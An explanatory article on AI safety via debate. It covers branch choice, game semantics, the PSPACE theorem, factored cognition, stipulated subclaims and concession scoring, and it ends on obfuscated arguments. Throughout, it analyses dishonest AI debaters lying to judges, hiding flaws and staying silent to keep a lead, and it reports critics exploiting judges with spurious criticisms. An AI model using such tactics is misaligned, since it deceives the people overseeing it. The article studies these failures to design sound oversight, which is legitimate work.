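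Small errors in the subclaims' probabilities add up. Suppose a claim is true only if 100 independent subclaims are all true, and the correct probability for each is 99%. If the defender says 99.9% for each, the claim appears to have a 90% chance of being true instead of 37%, although each number is off by less than one percentage point. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the final probability to change by less than K times the largest change in any single judgement. In this example, raising each subclaim's probability from 99% to 100% raises the final probability by 63 points, so K must be more than 63. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the number of steps.

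The number of samples needed to check a disputed step grows with the square of K. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires millions of samples, though the constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary.

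## Why let the opponent choose the branch?

A defender with a false claim wants the debate to move on to a subclaim that happens to be true. Letting the challenger choose the next subclaim stops the defender from steering the debate there. It doesn't disadvantage a careful honest defender, whose claim and subclaims are all true and who therefore has no reason to care which subclaim comes next.

### A winning strategy for each side

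Suppose the claim is true and the defender supports it with only true subclaims. Whichever one the challenger picks, the defender is again honestly defending a true claim in the next round. If the defender can find true subclaims in every round, the debate ends at a true leaf, which the judge accepts.

If the claim is false, the challenger can pick a false subclaim in every round, so the debate ends at a false leaf, which the judge rejects.

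The opponent chooses the branch so that each side can win whenever it is right, no matter what the other side does. Having one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece works for a similar reason. The cutter has to be content with whichever piece is left, just as the defender has to be ready to defend any subclaim.

Choosing the branch at random would protect an honest defender as well as letting the opponent choose, but it would rarely catch a dishonest one. In a debate with five rounds and ten subclaims per round, where each false claim has exactly one false subclaim, random choices would lead to the false leaf once in 100,000 debates. If the defender chose, it could pick a true subclaim in the first round, unless some other rule prevented it.

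Choosing a branch also commits the challenger to it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. One AI objects that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the other replies that this lemma follows easily from an earlier theorem. The dispute narrows to a single inference: if the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, then the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that this follows. The objector can't then move on to another lemma, because it claimed that the first mistake was in this one. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, since nobody knew how well people can check inferences full of words they don't understand.

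### What a single path can show

In a debate with 100,000 possible leaves, the judge sees only one. How the debate reached that leaf determines whether it is evidence about the others.

Suppose the judge initially thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true, and an honest defender always wins. A dishonest defender has one false subclaim in each list of ten, and wins if the challenger misses it in any of the five rounds. If the challenger picks the false subclaim with probability r in each round, then after seeing the defender win, the judge should think the claim is true with probability 1/(2 − r⁵).

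| Chance of picking the false subclaim in each round | Chance of reaching the false leaf | Probability that the claim is true if the defender wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 59% | 71% |
| 50% | 3% | 51% |
| 10% (random choice) | 0.001% | Just over 50% |

If the challenger is perfect, finding one true leaf is as good as checking the whole tree. If the challenger errs one time in ten, a true leaf gives the judge much weaker evidence, and if it picks branches at random, a true leaf gives almost none.

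The challenger must also have an incentive to find the flaw. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, which would feel safer than training AIs to beat each other. They rejected the idea because nobody has an independent test of honesty to base the reward on. The two AIs could tell consistent lies, and neither would have a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues therefore made the game zero-sum, so one debater's gain is always the other's loss.

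Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits that shows how much the choice of evidence matters. The judge, a simple neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were random. In the debate version, two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other trying to make the judge name any wrong one. Accuracy rose to 74.4%, even though the liar chose half the pixels. It rose to 88.9% when the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, but this also made the judge's task easier, because it only had to compare two digits. Before each move, these debaters could test thousands of continuations on the judge, so they played far better than debaters usually could.

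### "There exists" and "for all"

Logicians had been using games of this kind for decades to explain what makes a sentence true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, Leon Henkin proposed such a game in the late 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka soon extended it to the words "and" and "or". One player, ∃ ("there exists"), tries to show the sentence is true, and the other, ∀ ("for all"), tries to show it is false. Logicians sometimes call them Eloise and Abelard.

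If the sentence is "A and B", player ∀ chooses which part the game continues with, because both parts have to be true. If it is "A or B", player ∃ chooses, because one true part is enough. The sentence is true exactly when ∃ has a winning strategy. Dialogical logic, a related tradition, has the same rule for "and". In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*, one player asserts "not a, and (b or a)". The opponent attacks by asking for the second part, so the first player has to assert "b or a".

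A decomposition works like a long "and", since the defender vouches for every answer in it. That is why the choice of subclaim belongs to the challenger. The choice of decomposition belongs to the defender, who needs only one good argument and can ignore the bad ones. Over several rounds, a claim is true if:

there is a decomposition such that, for every subclaim, there is a decomposition such that, for every subclaim … the judge accepts the leaf.

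Negating this statement swaps "there is" and "for every" throughout. The claim is false if, for every decomposition, there is a subclaim such that, for every decomposition of that subclaim, there is a further subclaim, and so on, until the judge rejects the leaf. The original statement describes a winning strategy for the defender, and its negation describes one for the challenger. In any game of limited length with no draws, exactly one player has a winning strategy, as Ernst Zermelo knew in 1913.

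In their paper on the judge's time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to a circuit of AND and OR gates. The defender claims that the circuit outputs 0. An AND gate outputs 0 if either input is 0, so the defender points to an input that it says is 0. An OR gate outputs 0 only if both inputs are 0, so there the challenger points to an input that it says is 1. They work backwards this way until they reach one of the circuit's original input bits, which the judge looks up. For a circuit 20 gates deep, the judge reads at most 21 bits.

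For a logician, it is enough that a winning strategy exists. In a debate, an AI with limited computing power has to find it.

### Why debate can decide PSPACE

The best-known theorem about debate comes from the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues. It concerns statements in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. Take three bits, x, y and z, and this statement:

there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z such that (x = 1 or y = 1) and y ≠ z.

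The defender picks x, then the challenger picks y, then the defender picks z. If the defender starts with x = 1 and then gives z the opposite value to y, it always wins, so the statement is true. If the defender instead has to pick both x and z before the challenger picks y, the challenger can always win by making y equal to z, so the new statement is false. In either game, the judge checks only one set of three bits. With 100 bits there would be about 10³⁰ possible sets, and the judge would still check only one.

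Longer debates can settle harder problems. In the table, q is the question and H is the judge, which Irving and colleagues treat as a polynomial-time program.

| What the judge hears | What optimal play decides | Complexity class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question | H(q) | P: problems the judge can solve alone |
| One statement | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: problems whose solutions the judge can check |
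| A statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P: one level above NP |
| Polynomially many statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes only two sentences because it relies on the textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as an alternating statement of this kind.

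Halving shows why that is possible. A computer with s bits of memory has at most 2^s different states, so it either finishes within 2^s steps or repeats itself forever. The claim that X leads to Z in 2^k steps is true if *there is* a midpoint Y such that *both* halves, X to Y and Y to Z, take 2^(k−1) steps. A computation with 1,000 bits of memory could last for 2^1000 steps, more than any machine could run. The debate needs only 1,000 rounds, and in each one the defender writes down a 1,000-bit midpoint.

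Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer had published the mathematical core of this result in 1981, in a paper about an imaginary computer called an alternating Turing machine. Some of its states accept if at least one possible next step leads to acceptance, while others accept only if every next step does. Debate replaces these two kinds of state with two players. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that, in polynomial time, an alternating Turing machine can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

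Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and don't expect AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude that, at least in theory, debate could be limited by how capable the AIs are and how well people can train them, rather than by the judge.

### Why honesty should win for the defender

Alternating statements come with their structure already laid out. A question in ordinary language does not, so any similar argument has to assume that a suitable tree of subclaims exists. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, spelled out this assumption in a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by his fellow researcher Abram Demski. Shah's *Weak Factored Cognition* hypothesis is that every question with a correct answer has a tree of decompositions that supports the answer and meets three conditions:

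- A person can verify the answer at every leaf.
- A person can verify every other answer in the tree, assuming that the answers directly below it are correct.
- A person never accepts a wrong answer when the answers directly below it are correct.

*Strong Factored Cognition* also requires that people can break the question down themselves. Iterated amplification, another method for supervising AI, needs this strong version because people do the decomposing. Debate needs only the weak version because the debaters must find the tree, so it requires less of people but more of the AIs.

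Given the weak version, Shah argues that an honest first player always wins a debate of unlimited length. The first player states the correct answer along with the correct answers to the subquestions in the tree. The opponent must concede or dispute one of these answers, and each dispute brings the debate one step closer to a leaf. Because the tree is finite, an opponent that never concedes eventually reaches a leaf, where the judge checks the answer and rules for the first player. The first player therefore has nothing to gain from lying. If both players answer at the same time, an honest player wins at least half the time, which is the most a player can guarantee in a symmetric game.

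The first two of the three conditions protect honest defenders by ensuring that a true claim has an argument the judge can follow. The third, used in the proof that false claims have false subclaims, protects honest challengers. A judge who accepts only the most obvious inferences might never let a false claim through but would also reject many true ones.

Real debates have a limited number of rounds, so the tree must also be shallow enough. Shah thought that some questions probably have no such tree.

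### Ideal Debate

Rafael Harth simplified the method into a game called *Ideal Debate*. The defender gives an answer and a list of statements that support it, including the statement that the others imply the answer. The challenger only points to one item on the list. The defender then either supports that item with a new list or ends the debate, in which case the judge tries to verify it. The defender wins only if the judge is confident that the item is true, so the challenger wins if the judge thinks it is 80% likely.

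Harth gives each statement a difficulty and sets the scale so that the judge can verify anything up to 1. The challenger heads for the hardest statement it can reach. The defender knows this, so it chooses the tree whose hardest endpoint is as easy as possible. An honest defender can win if

min over trees T [ max over paths p in T of d(p) ] ≤ 1,

where d(p) is the difficulty of the statement at the end of the path.

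For example, suppose a defender could support its answer with three statements of difficulty 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4, or with three of difficulty 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and can't break any of them down further. The first list is easier on average, but the challenger would point to the statement of difficulty 1.4, which the judge can't verify, so the defender should choose the second list.

One can prove that an honest defender can win this game with a true answer exactly when the answer eventually enters a set built in stages. The set starts with all the statements the judge can verify directly. Each stage adds every statement that one can explain entirely in terms of those already in the set.

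The theorem covers only true answers, so it leaves open whether a liar could also win. Harth therefore assumes that any list supporting a false statement contains another false one. A liar can then beat a perfect challenger only by finishing on a false statement that looks simple and obviously true.

Harth thought it would be dangerous to run the game exactly as described. A very capable defender might try to manipulate the judge instead of arguing, and a challenger that can only point to a subclaim has no way to warn the judge. The defender also decides when the debate ends. Strict rules make the proof cleaner, but they prevent the challenger from reporting anything the rules don't anticipate.

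### Must the opponent dispute a subclaim?

Shah's argument depends on the opponent having only two options, to concede or to dispute a subclaim. Demski pointed out that the opponent can also ignore the defender's argument and build a rival one.

In Demski's example, the first player says that 2 + 2 is 4 because 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. The opponent says that 2 + 2 is 5 because 2 + 3 is 6 and 3 is one more than 2. When the first player asks which of the first player's subclaims is wrong, the opponent says it doesn't know. The first player's argument may be enormous, with an error hidden somewhere in it, and the opponent says its own argument proves that the error exists.

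If the debate turns to the rival argument, it may never end. The opponent can support "2 + 3 is 6" with "2 + 4 is 7", support that with "2 + 5 is 8", and so on. Each claim would follow from the next, so the debate would never reach a plain contradiction. If the debate is limited in length, the opponent only has to keep going until time runs out.

Shah assumed rules that make each player go into the other's argument, and Demski accepted the proof on that condition. Without those rules, a false claim still has a false subclaim, but an honest player may be unable to make the debate about it. Even so, an opponent can have a valid excuse for missing an error, because a long argument can hide it from an honest challenger.

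Demski also objected that some truths have no argument to support them. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, but no evidence of this survives. Then "fish" is the true answer to what Plato ate that day, yet no tree of subclaims could establish it.

Shah agreed that debate would not produce the answer "fish". He used "correct" to mean the answer people would want from an AI if they knew everything it knew. Here that would be something like "we can't tell from the information we have", perhaps with a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate. If an opponent disputed this, the honest player could challenge the opponent to give a better answer, and the opponent would fail. This reply seems right, but it narrows the claim made for debate, because a debater can win by giving the best-supported answer, which may be false.

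Shah first suggested that Weak Factored Cognition follows from Demski's assumption that someone can always explain what is wrong with a bad argument. He later conceded that it doesn't seem to follow, so it has to be assumed separately.

Demski and Shah also disagreed about the PSPACE theorem. Demski wrote in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that the theorem requires strange behaviour from the judge, who has to accept claims about gigantic computations until someone shows that they are wrong. Real judges also have weaknesses that a polynomial-time program need not have. Demski imagined a judge who can check the length of a delivery route but approves any route that the AI describes as "democratic" or "peaceful". With such a judge, the later rounds of a debate may be needed just to correct the judge's mistakes, leaving none for harder problems. Shah answered that the theorem was only meant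 to suggest how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, and that nobody took it as proof that debate is safe in messy situations.

### Who chose in OpenAI's debates

Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, both debaters attacked and defended in the same round, so there was no single challenger to choose the branch. As a precaution, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater pick the next subject from the contested objections.

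They could do this because they had told one debater to be honest and the other to be dishonest. In real training nobody would know which was which, so the rule could only serve as a stress test. It requires the honest debater to be right about every contested objection, not just one. In the example with primes, an honest debater would object that there are only four primes up to 10. The dishonest debater might avoid that subject by objecting to a true claim, such as that there are four primes from 11 to 20, and sending the debate there. The honest debater would still win because that count is correct.

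Demski noticed that this rule also lets the dishonest debater keep the debate on its own endless argument instead of the honest debater's short one. Shah replied that if this happened often, one could explore both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

Choosing at random between the two debaters' proposals caused a different problem, which Barnes and Christiano call looping. Whenever the dishonest debater chose, it could return to the same question. If the honest debater needs ten choices in a row to reach a leaf, and every dishonest choice sends the debate back to the start, the honest debater has about one chance in 1,000 of getting there without interruption.

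In 2020 they therefore made a debater give up a small part of its score to choose the branch. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is willing, it chooses. If both are, the system picks one of them at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate ends.

A debater should pay only if it expects to gain more from the next round than the fee. An honest debater that has found a false subclaim can expect such a gain, while a dishonest debater that is only stalling loses a little more each time it pays. The scheme helps less when a debater is sure there is an error but doesn't know where, since any branch it pays for will probably be true.

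### When an honest defender makes a mistake

A challenger that can pick any subclaim will also find honest mistakes, and one mistake is enough to lose a debate over a true claim. For example, a debater could correctly count eight primes but lose by wrongly splitting them into five and three.

Barnes and Christiano came close to this in one of their own examples, part of an honest argument about a physics puzzle with three icebergs. The argument already had more than 20 subclaims, although only one branch had reached a leaf. They noted that the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to decide the ninth subclaim. To repair the argument, the honest debater would have had to restructure that part to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

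Small error rates add up over a debate. In a debate with ten subclaims per round and five rounds, the defender states 50 subclaims. If each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A challenger that spots every error would therefore beat a true claim in almost four debates out of ten. Each subclaim would need a 99.9% chance of being right to reduce this to about one in 20.

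These losses matter in training because the verdict determines the reward. A model that gives the right answer with one careless subclaim gets the same reward as a model that lies. That may teach it to argue more carefully, but it may also teach it to prefer answers that are easy to defend over true ones.

Irving and colleagues accepted this harsh rule because the method depends on it. In competitive debating between people, a team loses points if it doesn't answer all of its opponents' arguments. In AI debate, a debater can win by refuting just one, so a single line of dispute can stand in for an enormous tree of arguments. They worried that judges would find this unnatural. If a debater makes one moving point and one weaker point, and the opponent shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still want to believe the moving one.

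They suggested two ways to soften the rule. Debaters could say how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Or a different pair of agents could take over at each step, and the judge would score each pair separately. The agents at step seven would then have no reason to defend a mistake that someone else made at step two. But the judge would have to decide whether individual statements in the middle of a debate were good or bad, which may be much harder than deciding who won. An amateur can count the score at the end of a game of Go but usually can't tell which moves were mistakes.

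## What happens to subclaims that nobody disputes?

In a debate with ten subclaims per list and five rounds, the challenger disputes five of the 50 subclaims. It may have checked the other 45 and found nothing wrong, or it may not know whether they are true. Either way, the debate continues as if they were true.

### Two ways to concede

A challenger that disputes none of the subclaims concedes the defender's whole argument. In the simplest versions of the game, the defender then wins.

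A debater can also concede an objection to its own argument. Suppose it says that a melting ice cube does not change the water level in a glass, and its opponent objects that this holds only for fresh water. In salt water the level rises slightly, because the meltwater is less dense than the salt water it displaced as ice. The debater can accept this correction and still have the better answer.

OpenAI's 2019 rules relied heavily on this second kind of concession. If a debater ceded an objection, it became part of that debater's argument. A debater who challenged an objection was, as Barnes and colleagues put it, "happy to die on the hill" of whether it was correct, because that question could then decide the whole debate.

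If the debaters ceded every objection, the judge decided immediately, even if rounds remained. The judge read the transcript, focusing on the latest round, and asked whether the claim was more accurate and helpful with the opponent's objection or without it.

A debater could therefore cede an objection without losing the debate. The debater with the ice cube gives up very little by ceding. But suppose a defender claims there are nine primes up to 20, five in the lower half and four in the upper. If it cedes that the lower half has only four, its own subclaims add up to eight. It has to challenge the objection and let that count decide the debate.

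### Stipulated subclaims

When the challenger disputes one subclaim, the others on the list become *stipulated*: neither side disputes them, and everyone treats them as true for the rest of the debate. For example, a defender claims that a medicine is safe for a patient because:

- (A) the patient is not allergic to it
- (B) the dose is within the recommended limit
- (C) it does not interact with the patient's other medicines

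Suppose the medicine is safe only if subclaims A, B and C are all true. The challenger disputes only C, so A and B are stipulated, meaning they are accepted without being judged. The judge then decides C correctly.

| Really false | Judge's decision on C | Result for the claim | Is the result right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only C | False | Rejected | Yes |
| A and C | False | Rejected | Yes |
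| Only A | True | Accepted | No |
| None | True | Accepted | Yes |

If C is false, the medicine is unsafe whether or not A and B are true, so the challenger can accept A and B without dispute. In general, assuming the undisputed subclaims are true doesn't make a false claim true, as long as the disputed subclaim is false.

But the judge learns nothing about A and B. The first two rows could produce the same debate, and so could the last two. A doctor who later used this debate as evidence that the patient has no allergy would be relying on a claim nobody had checked.

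Stipulation is more awkward under a majority rule. Suppose a claim is true if at least two of its three subclaims are true, and the defender asserts all three although only the first is true. The challenger disputes the second, and the judge rejects it. The first and third are still stipulated as true, so applying the majority rule would wrongly make the claim true. Letting the last round decide the debate avoids this mistake, because the defender loses for being wrong about the second subclaim. But the defender would also lose if the third subclaim were true, even though the claim would then be true.

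A false stipulation can even help the defender win the next round. Suppose the defender supports "there are nine primes up to 20" with two subclaims, "9 is prime" and "if 9 is prime, there are nine primes up to 20". If the challenger carelessly disputes the second, the first becomes stipulated. The defender can then win by listing 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19.

No competent challenger would let this happen with the number 9, but Barnes and Christiano describe how it can happen with claims that neither debater can check. The method is the same one that hid a single false leaf among true ones. In each round, the defender of a wrong answer relies on a statement that is about as likely to be true as false. After many rounds, either the disputed claim happens to be true, or the defender has collected many false claims that it is allowed to assume, and with enough of them it can defend almost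 anything.

### What can a judge infer from silence?

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. On that assumption, a claim that both debaters accept has the honest debater's support, so the judge can take it as true. (Cross-examination would let the debaters establish a pool of such claims before the main debate.)

The theory could still hold if the assumption is false. As long as an honest debater beats any dishonest one, honesty is the best strategy, however the judge treats two liars. Barnes and colleagues were less sure about training, where both models may lie for a long time. If the judge favours only complete honesty, neither model has a reason to lie slightly less. One reader thought training might still push the models somewhat towards honesty, since the more blatant liar would usually slip up first.

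When a debate ended early because the debaters had ceded every objection, judges were also told to assume that they would probably have accepted any ceded objection after a full debate, and that no other claim had an obvious objection they would probably have accepted.

Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was wrong. Debaters raise and cede objections to improve their chances of winning, and an objection can do that without being valid. In the example Barnes and colleagues give, a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning, so it gains from raising any objection that has a better chance than that.

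If the objection has a 20% chance of succeeding when challenged, the honest debater wins 80% of the time by challenging it. But if ceding the objection would leave an 85% chance of winning, the debater should cede. The judge would then assume that the objection was probably valid, although it would have failed 80% of the time if challenged.

What the judge can infer from a debater's silence also depends on that debater's chance of winning. If a debater with a 10% chance raises no objection, it knows of none with a better chance than 10%, which is quite strong evidence that the argument is sound. But a debater with a 90% chance may know of several good objections and stay silent because raising one would risk its lead. The judge therefore has to know how debaters decide when to object, but they decide this partly by predicting what the judge will infer. Barnes and colleagues had not resolved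 this circularity.

The payments that Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020 make it somewhat clearer why a subclaim goes undisputed. If neither debater will pay for another round, neither expects to gain more from it than the fee, though both could be mistaken.

### Could the debater have defended it?

*How should AI debate be judged?* (Demski, 2020) is an AI Alignment Forum discussion about what instructions human judges should follow. It includes a rule proposed by Paul Christiano that makes the judge's trust in a statement depend on how many rounds remain. If none remain, the judge makes a best guess. If N + 1 rounds remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended all its statements in a debate of N rounds.

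A sum shows how this is meant to work. The judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the defender claims that 3, 5, 8, 2, 9, 4, 7 and 6 add up to 44. The defender supports this by saying that the first four add up to 18 and the last four to 26. The judge can add 18 and 26 but can't check either subtotal. If there is time to split each half into pairs and the challenger doesn't object, the judge accepts both subtotals, because the challenger could have exposed a false one. If there is no time left, the challenger had no way to expose a false subtotal, so its silence is not evidence that they are correct.

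Christiano acknowledged that the assumption would be false early in training. Even at the end of training, if neither debater disputed a subclaim, the judge could infer only that neither expected to win by a significant margin in an N-round debate. It was an open research question what the judge should conclude if two conflicting answers could both survive N rounds.

In practice, OpenAI told its judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. A debater whose arguments were simple enough to settle in the remaining rounds usually beat one who relied on claims whose opposites were just as reasonable. Christiano also mentioned newer rules under which the debaters would return to the original claim after settling a disputed point. One of them might then realise that it should concede, though it would still be penalised for making an untenable claim.

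Demski was reminded of a high-school debating rule that any statement nobody refutes counts as established. Demski asked whether debaters would have a reason to justify their claims at all, and to do so honestly. In the example above, a dishonest defender might just say "45" and give no subtotals to attack. Demski also asked why people should trust justifications they can't fully check when one of the debaters is probably lying.

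Christiano replied that a debater who gives reasons will beat one who gives none and doesn't challenge the other's. Dishonest reasons may work at first, but opponents will eventually learn to challenge them. This is plausible if opponents can find the false reasons, but a judge can't tell from their silence whether they can.

Demski also worried that debaters who know when the debate will end can save their indefensible statements for last, and suggested ending debates at random times. Christiano's rule already offers some protection, because the judge infers nothing from silence once time has run out.

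In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski later distinguished between a statement that no single honest reply can defeat and a statement that would survive an entire debate. Demski thought training could fairly easily get debaters to make the first kind of statement, because a liar would lose on the next turn. But a judge who accepts an unchallenged claim about a huge computation is relying on it being the second kind. Early in training, that judge would have to accept many false statements as true.

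One commenter answered that debate would hardly be useful without this trust. A few bad claims can invalidate a whole tree, so judges who could not rely on the lower claims might need an exponential number of debates to find one good answer. Both points can be right, because a large debate needs a judge who trusts undisputed claims, and debaters early in training have not earned that trust.

### When agreement misleads

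Two debaters may agree and both be wrong, especially when they are copies of one model. Demski pointed out that such debaters may give the same answer early in training, long before that answer is good, and that the judge then can't reward either for beating the other. Rohin Shah thought ordinary machine learning techniques could deal with this, such as sampling again until the answers differ, or rewarding variety at first and gradually withdrawing the reward.

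A weak judge may do better when debaters who start with different answers are allowed to concede. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary debate, where neither side could change its answer, with a collaborative protocol. In that protocol, two expert models looked for the source of their disagreement and could adopt each other's answers. On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time with the collaborative protocol and 49.2% of the time with debate.

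Jiang and colleagues call it an *agreement trap* when both experts settle on the wrong answer. Their model assumes that the judge almost always accepts an agreement, so the trap nearly always produces a wrong verdict. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, one expert starts with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. They come to agree on the right answer 50 times and on the wrong one 20 times, and still disagree on the other 30. A judge who accepts every agreement and otherwise guesses will be right about 65 times, compared with about 50 if the experts could never concede. For a judge who can only guess, concessions help as long as they lead to the right answer more often than to the wrong one.

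These experts had no reason to hide anything. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say a dishonest model would affect both protocols similarly. Their result supports allowing concessions between cooperative experts, but it doesn't show that a judge can trust agreement between models that gain from deceiving people.

Debaters may also fail to object because neither can find the flaw. In one of the 2019 debates, Beth Barnes argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because without energy losses it would allow a perpetual motion machine, but could not say which step was flawed. Under OpenAI's rules, an argument counted as correct if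 the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so an honest debater who knew something was wrong, but not where, counted as having no objection.

The most worrying case is when debaters know about a flaw and gain by keeping quiet. Irving and colleagues made debate zero-sum to avoid this. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warn that debaters might ignore each other's mistakes if both are rewarded when both answers look good, or if both are penalized when the debate is inconclusive.

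Demski's essay quotes an example from Kovařík in which a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If a confused judge declares a draw, the debater should point out the flaw. If a confused judge makes both sides lose, the debater should keep quiet.

Zero-sum rewards remove this temptation, but they also discourage honest agreement. In one version of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only material flaws. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the critic's reward was the fraction of votes against it. A critic who confirmed a correct solution and fully convinced the judge would get 0, while one who invented a flaw and won two of the eight votes would get 0.25.

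Kenton and colleagues mention concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which critics did exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. With rewards like these, a capable critic has a strong incentive to object whether or not its objections are true. Its silence would therefore be good evidence that a solution is correct, but its objections would be much weaker evidence that the solution is wrong.

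### Making honest concession pay

Demski's essay proposes a scoring system under which a debater with nothing true left to say should prefer to concede. The judge evaluates each new statement as if nobody will refute it. If it seems to defeat the previous statement decisively, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0 for that turn. The debate can stop at random after any turn.

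Demski imagines a person who finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and recommends bringing donuts to work. This convinces the judge, so the first AI has −2 points and the second has +1. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This convinces the judge again, which brings both scores to −1, and the second AI concedes.

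The penalty is larger than the reward because a liar might get the last word. Suppose a debater makes a false but convincing objection. The debate stops there with probability p, and otherwise the opponent refutes the objection. The liar's expected score is:

- with a penalty of 1: 1 − (1 − p) = p
- with a penalty of 2: 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

If p is 10%, lying is worth 0.1 points with the smaller penalty and −0.8 with the larger one. Conceding is worth 0, so it is better than lying only with the larger penalty. The points also accumulate, so a debater who has already lied has no reason to keep defending the lie. In a zero-sum debate with a single final verdict, by contrast, a losing debater should try anything that might still work.

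Demski saw another possible advantage in allowing both debaters to be honest. Researchers could then penalise lying without disrupting the game, if they had a tool that could detect it inside a neural network. In ordinary debate, the second player may have to defend a worse answer because the first has already given the best one. The drawback is that honest debaters would concede almost immediately, leaving little training data for the later stages of a debate, where they need to learn how to answer dishonest objections.

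Shah's main criticism was that the larger penalty also discourages true objections. Suppose the first debater lies. The second knows the correct reply but expects the first to answer it with another convincing lie 60% of the time. Ignoring the chance that the debate stops, the expected score for replying is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 points, so the second debater does better by conceding and leaving the lie unchallenged. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem, because the chance of a successful dishonest reply would have to stay below 50% in every case.

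Shah also argued that no scoring system based on the judge's reactions could single out honesty if every argument, true or false, had a convincing reply. True and false statements would then work the same way for the debaters, so even if honesty were a stable strategy, some form of dishonesty would be just as stable.

This undermined the original case for the scores, which Demski had designed to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. If convincing lies never run out, no scoring system lets the judge tell honest debaters from dishonest ones. If they do run out, or are harder to find than honest replies, the dishonest debater should eventually lose even without these scores. Demski added a note to the essay conceding that it gave little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring, and later commented that the situation "would have to be pretty weird" for the scores to be useful.

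Demski still had a weaker hope that training might produce honest debaters, even if there is a convincing lie against every true statement. Lies may be harder to find during training than honest replies, so debaters might learn to be honest first and then have no easy way to start lying well. Demski admitted that it would be hard to become confident in the assumptions behind this.

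## What must the challenger know to find the false part?

A challenger can be certain that a claim is false and still not know which subclaim to dispute. Suppose a defender claims that 367 people all have different birthdays, and supports this with one subclaim per person that nobody else in the group shares that person's birthday. There are only 366 possible dates, counting 29 February, so at least two of these subclaims are false. But the challenger can't tell which ones are false without finding out when people were born.

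In ordinary logic, if A and B aren't both true, then A is false or B is false. Intuitionistic logic doesn't allow this step, because a proof of "one or the other" has to establish which one. Refuting "A and B" therefore isn't enough to refute A or to refute B. Similarly, the proof that a false claim has a false subclaim shows that the defender's answers can't all be right, but it doesn't show the challenger which one is wrong.

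The 2018 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that debaters are powerful enough to evaluate every subclaim themselves. Li and colleagues call this assumption a serious obstacle in practice.

### One right choice per level

To be sure of winning, the challenger has to pick a false subclaim at every level, because picking a true one even once can lose the debate. It doesn't need to find all the false ones, and it doesn't need to explain what is wrong until the debate reaches a leaf.

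If the challenger picks correctly with probability r at each level, independently of the other levels, it reaches a false leaf after d levels with probability r^d.

| Chance of a correct choice at each level | Success over 10 levels | Success over 20 levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 50% (guessing between two branches) | 0.1% | About one in a million |

A challenger that correctly chooses a false subclaim nine times out of ten at each level loses about two out of three debates with ten levels. To win 90% of debates with 20 levels, it would have to choose correctly about 99.5% of the time.

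These figures assume that every choice is equally hard. The first few choices may well be the hardest, because they are between the largest branches. When Barnes and Christiano drew out dishonest arguments from their physics debates, they couldn't tell at any of the early branch points which half contained the mistake.

### A number nobody knows how to factor

An argument is *obfuscated* if neither debater can find its flaw with the computation available to them, though both may know it has one. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a reasonable time.

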